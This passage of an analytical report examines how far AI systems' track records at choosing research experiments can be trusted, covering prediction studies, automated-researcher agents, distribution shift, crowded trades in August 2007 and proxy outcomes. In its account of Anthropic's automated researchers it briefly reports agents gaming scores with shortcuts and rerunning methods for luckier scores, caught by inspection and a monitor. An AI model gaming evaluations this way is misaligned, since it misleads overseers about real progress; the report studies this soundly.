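Zhong and colleagues tested whether the low match reflected originality on the agents' part. They had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The AI proposals with no human counterpart did worst. This is evidence against originality as the explanation for the low match, but it depends on the experts' ability to tell which ideas would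 succeed.

### Predicting which experiment will win

Experts may not be good at predicting which research idea will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Each pair came from one paper that tested both ideas under comparable conditions. They counted the idea that won on more benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores) as the better one.

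Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of research ideas and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than anything in the model's training data. The system, which could also search for earlier papers, picked the winner 77% of the time. Luck can't explain this result, because about 27 independent choices are enough to distinguish a hit rate that high from chance.

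GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% before training and 77.0% after training only on which idea had won. This more accurate version gave no reasons for its answers. Wen and colleagues also tried training the model to write out its reasoning before answering, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. Those versions scored about 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that much of the reasoning in the examples was unsound even when the answer was right, because the untrained model was close to guessing. In this experiment, a laboratory that insisted on written reasons would have had to use a version that scored about 48%. A stronger model might reason well enough to avoid this problem.

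The untrained model may not have been as bad as it looks, because Wen and colleagues asked every question in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that was consistent on 80% of pairs and right on 65% of those would score only 52%. Earlier studies cited in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* found that models pick the better idea more often than chance.

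For comparison, 25 researchers, five per area, judged 45 pairs from their own areas of language research, spending about nine minutes on each answer. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even if we count only the best researcher in each area, picked after the results were known, the total is 27. Luck could account for a gap of seven pairs out of 45, so this is weak evidence that the system is better than experts, though it is stronger evidence that the experts weren't very good at the task.

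The researchers didn't agree much with each other either. Individuals sided with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people decided by tossing coins. If these researchers are typical, agreement with experts is a poor test of whether a model can pick ideas that work. The experts in *TASTE* had more time and talked to each other, but nobody has checked whether that made them better at predicting results.

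Wen and colleagues found that the system was similarly accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. This suggests it hadn't just learned to favor the newer idea, a shortcut that would often work because papers usually present a new method that beats older ones. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system more likely to choose them, though it slightly favored longer descriptions.

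Published papers are still an unusual sample because many failed ideas never appear in print, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated, that researchers had already carried out. The system was 63.6% accurate. This test is closer to the laboratory's situation than the one that produced the 77%, but with so few ideas the result could be luck.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach with records from Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark results until it shut down. Small models trained on those records matched or beat much larger general models at picking the better idea. The researchers haven't yet shown whether shortlisting ideas with these small models leads to better research.

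### Letting the predictions decide

A prediction becomes a research choice when it determines which experiment runs next. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four US universities, tests predictions used this way, drawing on more than 2,600 experiments in nine research settings. The experiments took over 171,000 hours on high-end AI chips, or roughly 66 hours each, which helps explain why such collections are rare.

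In one study, researchers gave models lessons from past experiments and asked them to rank new ones. They scored the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. Lessons from the same setting raised the correlation by 0.27. The models then chose experiments over several rounds, with a fixed limit on how many they could select. Lessons from the same setting raised the best improvement they found by 15.8%, so an improvement of 20 points would become about 23. Lessons from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

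These are real choices with measured results, and they suggest that a laboratory could improve its AI system by giving it records of the laboratory's past experiments. Adding lessons from such records sometimes improved the rankings more than switching models did. But the comparison is between models with and without the lessons, so it doesn't show whether either chooses better than the laboratory's staff.

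*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts on eight open-ended research problems of the kind that leading AI companies work on. A model designs an experiment, sees the result and designs the next one, until it has used 40 hours on a high-end AI chip or 120 hours have passed. A separate AI agent writes the code, so that the score depends as little as possible on programming skill. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

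The score, or multiplier, is a ratio of computing time, so a model that reaches the expert's result in half the computing time has a multiplier of 2. The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the experts, but its advantage could be small.

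Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier, which measures how much computing good choices could save, has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which measure how much further those choices take the research, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration. The multiplier can grow faster than the scores if progress on a problem slows as the easy improvements run out. For example, if an expert spends the second half of the budget raising a score from 80 to 82, a model that reaches 82 halfway through has a multiplier of 2, even if it then gets stuck at 83.

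*TasteVal* is the closest of these tests to the laboratory's comparison, because the model and the experts work on the same problems and the experiments determine who did better. But eight problems are a small sample. And because people chose all of them, the test measures only skill at choosing experiments once someone has decided what to work on.

### Anthropic's test of next steps

Anthropic has also studied decisions its researchers made during ordinary work. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher had chosen a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's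 suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

Anthropic's best model in November 2025, Opus 4.5, won 51% of these comparisons, and its best in April 2026, Mythos Preview, won 64%. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than the researchers.

Suppose two people each throw a fair die, and the higher number wins. If someone counts only the rounds in which the first player threw a 1 or a 2, the second player wins 75% of them. Both players are equally good, but the count leaves out the first player's better throws.

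A footnote in Anthropic's report covers the opposite selection, 127 other moments where the researcher's next step was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time on these, so it doesn't simply favor suggestions from AI. This comparison isn't fair either, because it leaves out the researcher's bad choices.

The two results together give a rough idea of what a fair test might find. If a share d of all decisions resembled the detours and the rest resembled the strong moves, the model's overall win rate would be

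0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If half of all decisions were detours, the model would win 42% of the time. Detours would have to make up about 68% of decisions for it to match the researchers. This assumes that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview and that every decision resembles one group or the other, though many are probably in between.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at avoiding mistakes that researchers make. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so in these 129 comparisons the judge knew what the researcher's step had led to but had to guess what the model's would have led to.

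### Agents that run their own experiments

In other work at Anthropic, AI agents have chosen experiments, run them and used the results to decide what to try next. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude agents to work on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one, as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is

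performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 75% of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they could invent new methods and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 97% is the best of many attempts on the same test.

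The agents' methods didn't always work in new settings. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried a third, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked on.

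Agents succeeded in many directions that Wen, Qiu and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers were in the same position as the laboratory staff whose system favors a proposal they would reject, and vetoing these directions would have lost good results. People still helped by assigning directions. Agents given different starting directions made faster progress than agents left to choose their own, which soon settled on the same few approaches.

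Some high scores came from tricks. On the mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the research problem. On the coding problems, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models made more mistakes. The researchers discovered this only by looking at what the agents had done.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger comparison of agents with people in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent chose a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score and chose again, for up to 48 hours. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best agent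 method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

Most of that advantage could come from the number of attempts. There were about four human ideas per fault, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If both groups' ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four only about 1.0. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The scoring also put single attempts at a disadvantage, because a method had to improve every one of several benchmarks to score above zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

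Chen and colleagues also ran a better test of the agents' taste. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets had the same chance to improve through trial and error, and they did about equally well. So the agents' starting points were about as useful as the researchers', though the starting point mattered less because an agent could drop a poor idea after giving it a fair try.

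The best methods also reduced the faults on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a test of the model's behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is much better than the earlier project's half-point gain, although the two projects used different problems and measures.

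This project comes closest to keeping a proper track record. Before each trial, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the score. The collection includes 1,601 methods, both failures and successes. But it contains far fewer separate ideas, since 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. A monitoring system also flagged 39 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score.

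### How much of a record is this?

AI systems have a small, mostly favorable record so far at choosing short machine-learning experiments with an automatic score. The best model in *TasteVal* used less computing than the best experts, and the agents' own starting points did as well as those of experienced safety researchers. This record gives the laboratory some reason to take its system's top pick seriously, even though the staff ranked it near the bottom.

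The agents' wins over people are weaker evidence for the laboratory than they seem, because it can run only five experiments a month. An agent that gets 150 quick attempts can succeed with mediocre judgment by trying many things and keeping what works. A system that ranks fifty proposals has to pick the good ones before anyone runs them. The experiments with a fixed limit on selections are therefore more relevant to the laboratory than the contest with 28 researchers, although the contest's result was more striking.

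AI systems have almost no track record of choosing which problems deserve attention. They look worse than people at this, but the evidence consists of experts' opinions and resemblance to published work. The experts often disagreed, and when Wen and colleagues checked experts' predictions against results, the experts did no better than chance. So the tests don't establish that models are bad at choosing problems, but they also give a laboratory no reason to rely on models' choices.

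The favorable results also come from different systems. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, *TasteVal*'s best result came from Opus 5.5, and the two teams of automated researchers ran mainly on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Their successes therefore can't be combined into a track record for any one system. They do show that AI systems can be good at choosing experiments, which makes a good record from a new system more believable.

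The laboratory's log is the only record of how well its AI system chooses research for that laboratory. After a year, the log would still be too short to confirm that the system chooses modestly better than the staff.

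## When does a good record stop applying?

Even a long enough log would prove the system's skill only under the conditions in which the laboratory kept that log. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a chooser built its record and those in which people rely on that record.

A record is an average over different kinds of choice, so it depends on the mix:

overall hit rate = sum over all kinds of (share of choices × hit rate on that kind)

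Suppose the laboratory's system picks the better of two proposals 70% of the time for small models and 50% of the time for large ones. If 90% of last year's choices were about small models, its record is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. If half of next year's choices are about large models, the staff should expect 60%. They can calculate that drop beforehand if they kept separate results for small and large models. But if the system's success rate for small models falls from 70% to 55%, they will learn of it only from new results.

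Distribution shift can reach a research chooser in four ways:

- The cases change, for example because the laboratory moves to a new field or to larger models.
- The link between signs and success changes, so that a feature that used to mark good proposals no longer does.
- The chooser changes, because the developer replaces the model with a new version.
- The chooser's own influence changes the results, because researchers follow its advice and its score then depends on what they do.

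### Unfamiliar cases

When a hospital uses an AI tool on new patients, the tool's past record may no longer apply. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts the causes into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behavior. A new setting alone can be enough to make a tool less accurate. The paper's supplement describes a system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals.

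Such losses are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on data from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC, the accuracy measure in the sepsis studies. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-image contest fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety doctors see. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard, and a system that can't tell when an image is unfamiliar may still answer confidently.

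A ranking can make unfamiliar cases even harder to notice, because one of the fifty proposals comes first even if all of them are unlike anything in the system's record. A new kind of case doesn't always lead to failure, but it is a reason to test the system again. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, found some methods that carried over to other models and some that didn't.

### Old signs with a new meaning

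In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model because the pandemic had caused many false alerts. For example, if 40 of 135 patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis, the share is 30%. If 300 Covid patients then arrive with fevers but no bacterial sepsis, the share falls to 40 of 435, or 9%. A model that gives a fever the same weight as in 2019 will now raise many false alarms. The change in patients also changed how likely a patient with a fever was to have sepsis, so one event can cause both kinds of shift.

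A good record can stop applying when only the way information is recorded changes. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate after new data management software began recording identical measurements slightly differently. Its accuracy recovered once researchers adjusted its inputs. Another model, built to find hip fractures in X-rays, relied heavily on details such as which scanner had taken the image. If the laboratory's system similarly relies on the layout of proposals, a new template could make its rankings worse even if the research stayed the same.

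A good record can also stop applying once researchers have made the easy improvements. Suppose half of the laboratory's experiments on cleaning training data succeed, and the system learns to favor them. After thirty such experiments, the data are mostly clean, and perhaps one in ten of the next ones will work. The system may still rank them at the top because the earlier ones succeeded, even though those improvements can't be made again.

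### August 2007

A good record can also stop applying because too many other people rely on the same signals. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative stock funds suffered unprecedented losses. According to press reports, they lost 5% to 30% that month. Yet the US stock market rose on the first two days of the losses.

These funds bought stocks they expected to do well and *shorted* stocks they expected to do badly, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. With equal amounts on both sides, the effects of a general rise or fall in the market should cancel out.

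Khandani and Lo couldn't see quant funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better, betting that prices would partly reverse. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to growing competition, better trading technology and calmer markets.

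Funds typically made up for such declines by borrowing. To match its 1998 returns in 2007, the simulated strategy needed about $9 of positions (bought and shorted stocks together) for every $1 of investors' money, instead of $2. That also multiplied its losses:

| August 2007 | Return with $2 of positions per $1 | Return with $8 of positions per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
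| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo propose that the losses spread in four steps:

1. A large fund or a bank's trading desk closed its positions in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. It sold the stocks it owned and bought back those it had shorted, which moved prices against anyone with the same positions.
2. Many other funds had those positions, because similar methods applied to the same historical data tend to produce the same bets.
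3. These funds cut their own positions to limit their losses or to satisfy their lenders, and so pushed prices further in the same direction.
4. By Thursday evening the selling had run its course, and on Friday prices largely recovered.

A fund that followed the simulated strategy with $8 of positions per $1 of capital and kept them would have finished Friday about 7% below Monday's close. One that sold everything on Thursday evening would have lost 25%.

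The quick rebound is the main evidence that the signals still worked. Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to show that such losses can occur regardless of the signals' quality. Suppose many funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and short every stock with an even one. If one large fund then closes its positions quickly, the others will lose money, even though the numbers never predicted anything.

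Testing the simulated stock strategy on the 1998 crisis would have given false reassurance about 2007. Russia's default in August 1998 caused huge losses at hedge funds that traded bonds, but the strategy showed no sign of stress. By 2007, far more money was in such strategies, and more of it belonged to funds that also held other investments and might have to sell stocks to cover losses elsewhere. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves that large should almost never happen, so more likely the risk estimates from earlier years no longer applied.

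Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because all their evidence is indirect. In a 2011 follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, they conclude that funds cut positions throughout July. Their simulations also point to a brief burst of selling on August 1 and a longer one on August 6. From August 8, traders who normally take the other side of such sales temporarily withdrew.

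Crowded trades still cause losses, though usually less suddenly. *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (Mackenzie and Cooper, Reuters, July 2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that the average gain for the year at funds that trade by algorithm fell from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8% about two weeks later. The losses came from bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market, and heavy borrowing by small investors in Korea amplified many of the price moves. Funds run by human stockpickers also lost money over the same period (2.2%), so crowding isn't only a problem for algorithms.

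### Many laboratories, one chooser

Laboratories that use similar AI models could end up doing the same research. Suppose ten laboratories each choose five experiments from the same list of fifty. Together they will run about 33 different experiments if they choose at random, but only five if they all follow the same AI system.

Suppose also that 30% of the system's picks work, compared with 20% of random ones. The ten laboratories together would then make an average of 1.5 discoveries with the system and 6.5 without it. Yet each laboratory would correctly record a higher success rate for the system's picks. Real laboratories have different projects and data, so their picks would overlap less than this, but no laboratory can measure the overlap from its own record alone.

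Laboratories don't borrow against their experiments, so research has no equivalent of the forced selling in 2007. The damage would come more slowly, as laboratories duplicated each other's work and all neglected the same promising ideas. Some evidence suggests that AI already narrows research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that scientists who use AI tools gain influence, while science as a whole covers less ground. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* explains that popular topics attract "lonely crowds", in which many papers cite the same work but have little to do with one another. This research is about AI tools in general, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI systems chose the topics.

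### A new version with an old reputation

When a developer updates the laboratory's system, the new version hasn't made any of the choices in the old version's record, though the staff may trust it because the old one did well. Updates can come quickly. Anthropic's best model went from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview in about five months, and a laboratory that scores five choices a month would have scored only about 25 in that time.

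The old record isn't worthless, since a developer usually builds a new version with similar methods and data. Its value depends on how much hit rates tend to change from one version to the next. If the old version had a hit rate p over n independent choices, and an update typically moves the true rate up or down by τ (the standard deviation of the change), the old record is worth about as much as

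p(1 − p) / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

scored choices by the new version. Suppose the old version was right on 60% of 60 choices and updates typically move the rate by 5 percentage points. The old record then counts as 0.24 / (0.0025 + 0.004), or about 37 choices. After a second update of the same kind it counts as about 27. Even an endless record of the old version would count as no more than 96 choices by its immediate successor.

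The laboratory would need to see several updates to estimate τ, and an unusually large update could make the old record nearly useless. Newer versions are often better, but a developer may judge them on tests that have little to do with choosing research. The second Epic Sepsis Model was better than the first, but hospitals could know this only because researchers tested it separately. Even when the model stays the same, a change to its instructions or search tools can change its rankings, so the staff should judge the model, instructions and tools as one system.

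The staff could have the new version rank last year's proposals, then compare its ranking with the known results. But if they ran only ten of fifty proposals, they have no results for the other forty. If the new version's top five were unrelated to the earlier choices, the staff would, on average, have run only one of them. They could have it rank just the ten they ran, but that would test it only on proposals that the old version or the staff had already favored. The test also fails if the results were in the new version's training data.

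### When advice changes what happens next

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi argues that successful predictions become harder to interpret once people act on them. The paper discusses AI systems that predict which discoveries scientists will make or suggest what they should study. In one contest, for example, systems had to predict which pairs of AI research concepts that had never been studied together would later become connected.

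Developers usually test such a system on past discoveries, which its predictions can't have influenced because the scientists never saw them. If the system does well, it has learned something about how researchers choose topics or about the subject itself.

A good record may stop applying when researchers start using the system, because its predictions can then affect what they do. A prediction is *performative* if making it affects whether it comes true. If an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of cash, customers may withdraw their money and cause the shortage. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a forecast of many infections makes people more careful. Scientists might take up a topic because the system predicts it will be important, or avoid it because they expect too much competition.

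Suppose 20% of possible topics would become popular without anyone promoting them. When nobody sees its list, 60% of a skilled system's picks become popular. The developer then publishes the list, and researchers take up half of the listed topics they would otherwise have ignored. The skilled system's success rate rises to 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80%. A system that picks topics at random would score 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% if its list were published too, the same as the skilled system scored when nobody saw its list.

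Khosrowi lists five effects that a system could have on research:

| Effect | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Researchers would make the discovery anyway | They make it sooner |
| Expansion | Nobody would pursue a worthwhile project | Someone pursues it |
| Misdirection | Nobody would pursue a poor project | Someone pursues it |
| Foreclosure | Someone would pursue a worthwhile project | Nobody pursues it |
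| Prevention | Someone would pursue a poor project | Nobody pursues it |

A log of results doesn't show which of these effects occurred. A success might be expansion or only acceleration, depending on what researchers would have done otherwise. Foreclosure and prevention leave no results because nobody ran the projects. A system could therefore have an excellent record while drawing people away from better work.

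The usual test, which compares a system's suggestions with past discoveries, also favors speeding up work scientists would do anyway over expanding what they study. A valuable project that no scientist would have thought of counts as a mistake. Scientists may also be likely to study something because it is well funded or because the right people know each other, so accurately predicting that they will study it doesn't show that they should.

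One objection is that funding agencies and famous professors also create the trends they predict, and nobody knows what would have happened without their influence. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads the same bias much more widely, and that developers can often correct a system more easily than anyone can correct people. This reply is convincing if a few systems advise a whole field, but less so for one laboratory whose competitors choose differently.

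The argument is strongest when people score the system by citations or the popularity of topics, because researchers' attention directly produces both. It is weaker for the laboratory, because ranking an experiment first doesn't make it improve a model. The system's influence could still matter if the staff expect its picks to succeed and spend longer getting them to work. Foreclosure remains a problem however the laboratory scores the system's picks.

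Sometimes researchers can partly estimate what would have happened without a tool. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared research after AlphaFold's release on proteins whose structures had been unknown and proteins whose structures were already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second, but they found no evidence so far of more early-stage drug development. This looks like an overall increase in basic research, although some of the extra work may have come at the expense of other proteins. AlphaFold doesn't recommend research topics, but the comparison shows that a tool's influence can be measured when it affects some areas much more than others.

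### Which shifts can a laboratory detect?

New kinds of cases are the easiest to notice, because staff can compare new proposals with old ones before any results arrive. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes simulated shifts in 186,266 eye images and concludes that effective detection tools exist, but recommends trying them on shifts that have affected a real product. Such tools can show that the cases look different, but not whether the system will choose worse.

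Developers can test whether a system's success carries over to a new field by leaving a field out of training and testing the system on it. Scientific Judge, the model trained to predict citations, passed such a test. Passing makes success in another new field more likely, but developers can only hold back fields they already have data for, and the next field may be less similar to those the system was trained on.

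Holding back recent data can show whether the link between signs and success has changed. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag built an algorithm that checks whether a model based on older data is still the best predictor of a later outcome, either for everyone or for some group of patients. The laboratory could similarly train one version on results up to last year and another on those plus newer results, then compare them on experiments neither has seen. If the updated version does clearly better, the old signs have probably lost some of their value.

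But the laboratory has far less data than a health insurer. If the system's hit rate fell from 60% to 50%, the staff would need about 190 new choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if they knew the old rate exactly. At five choices a month, that would take more than three years. Held-back data also can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet. For example, a test on patients from 2019 couldn't have shown what a fever would mean in April 2020.

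Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running a tool silently at a new site, so that it makes predictions but clinicians don't see them. A laboratory could test a new version of its system the same way. Hiding the system's output keeps it from influencing the results, which makes the test fairer but leaves that influence unmeasured. Measuring it requires some research to continue without the system's advice, ideally in a randomized comparison. Finlayson and colleagues also tell clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgment. That advice is less useful to the laboratory, because disagreement with the staff may mean that the system has stopped working or that it has found something they missed.

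Crowding is the hardest shift for a laboratory to detect on its own, because the evidence is in other laboratories' plans. Competing AI companies have much the same reasons as hedge funds to keep those plans secret.

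## How can research choices be scored when results take years?

The laboratory can keep checking its system's record because each experiment takes only weeks. Many research choices take much longer to produce results. If the director asks the system whether to spend the next few years on a new training method or a new kind of computer chip, nobody will know for years whether its answer was good.

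### How long results take

People often say that medical research takes an average of 17 years to reach patients. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process. One added up delays from separate studies, including a step that took anywhere from 6 to 13 years, so its total should have been 17 to 23 years. Another study started from very highly cited papers and traced each treatment back to its first description. The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half ran from 14 to 44.

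These delays vary. In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discussed how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines before the end of that year. But those vaccines drew on decades of earlier research, so the length of the delay depends on where you start counting.

Slow results can also make a track record look better than it is. Morris and colleagues cite a review in which clinical trials with positive results took four to five years to be published, while those with negative or null results took six to eight. Suppose an AI system picks 20 trials and ten succeed. After five and a half years, all ten successes have been published but none of the failures, so the system appears never to have been wrong.

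Some papers wait far longer for recognition. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which get few citations for years and then suddenly get many. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measure how far it fell below that line in between:

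B = sum over the years up to the peak of (line − actual citations) / (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

The score is higher when a paper's citations come after a long delay. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper that nobody cites for 50 years, and that then gets 100 citations in a year, scores 2,450, but it scores only 450 if the delay is ten years. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen scores 2,258. Its citations took off in 1994, and those of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide took off in 2007.

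Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so they conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. But nearly 90% of papers had already passed their peak and declined sharply, so it isn't the usual pattern either. An idea can also be useful long before its paper is widely cited. Scientists had used principal component analysis, a way of summarizing data, for decades before Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on it "awoke" in 2002.

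About 80% of the top sleeping beauties, papers that were recognized late, got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Specialists in the original field may therefore be the wrong people to score a laboratory's project.

### Ten successors before the first result

Suppose results take five years and the developer replaces the laboratory's system every six months. By the time anyone can score the first version's first choice, the laboratory will be using the eleventh version.

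If each version makes five long-term choices a month, it makes 30 before it is replaced. Thirty independent choices are enough to confirm a hit rate of about 75%, but not a smaller advantage. The record is also out of date by the time the last result arrives. If the first version was right 60% of the time, and each update typically moves the true hit rate up or down by 5 percentage points, the laboratory learns about as much from that version's 30 choices as it would from seven choices by the version then in use.

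The laboratory could keep using the old version because it has a track record. But it would then be relying on a system more than five years old, in a field where a model's abilities can change greatly within one year.

### Scoring an early sign instead

A *proxy outcome* is an early, measurable stand-in for the result that matters. The laboratory could score a long project by its first small-scale results or by how often other researchers cite it within two years.

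Choosing by an imperfect proxy can still be much better than choosing at random. Suppose the laboratory uses a proxy to pick the best of 100 proposals. The proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with final value, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the winner is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only 1.5 above it on final value, so the proxy exaggerates how good the winner is.

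A proxy becomes unreliable when there is a way to raise it without raising the final value. Suppose 20 of every 100 projects have lasting value. Sixteen of those 20 get many early citations, and so do 8 of the other 80, so two thirds of the heavily cited projects are worthwhile. A system trained on early citations then learns that crowded topics get cited, and it moves most of its proposals there. Now only 10 of every 100 projects have lasting value. Eight of those get many early citations, and so do 60 of the other 90. A track record based on citations would show a great improvement, because the number of heavily cited projects has nearly tripled, from 24 to 68, but only 12% of them are now worthwhile.

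Some kinds of work earn more citations than others. Morris and colleagues cite a study in which papers introducing a new statistical technique to medicine took four to six years to reach 25 citations, while an article explaining statistics could reach 500 in the same time. A system rewarded for citations might therefore recommend explaining techniques over inventing them. Scientific Judge, the model trained to predict which papers get cited, could have learned the same preference.

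Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress such heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo, using only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The irregular heartbeats were a good predictor of death, but the drugs that suppressed them made patients more likely to die.

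*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists three conditions for training an AI system on a proxy:

- Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the real task.
- That link survives the move from training to actual use.
- The system's performance survives the move too.

A developer can test the first condition only by measuring success on the real task at least some of the time. This is often possible when the proxy is a small-scale result. For example, Anthropic's automated researchers developed a method on small models, and Anthropic then tried it on a production model and found no clear improvement. When results take five years, the developer has to test the proxy on projects that began at least five years ago, and the link between the proxy and real success may have changed since.

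The laboratory also needs results from projects that scored badly on the proxy. If it continues only projects with promising early results, it will learn how many of them disappoint, but not how many good projects it dropped.

### Judging people over longer periods

Funders of human scientists can choose a person and wait for results instead of scoring the work early. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US charity, supports biomedical researchers for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, more often pays for a specified project, reviews it sooner and is less tolerant of failure.

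Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments, and compared how much each group's output changed afterwards. If the HHMI group went from four papers a year to seven and the prizewinners went from four to five, the estimated effect of the HHMI appointment would be two extra papers a year.

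The HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than the comparison group and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, with 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. Having more of both suggests that they took bigger risks, and their research also moved toward new topics. A funder who stopped supporting them after the first few flops might have missed the hits.

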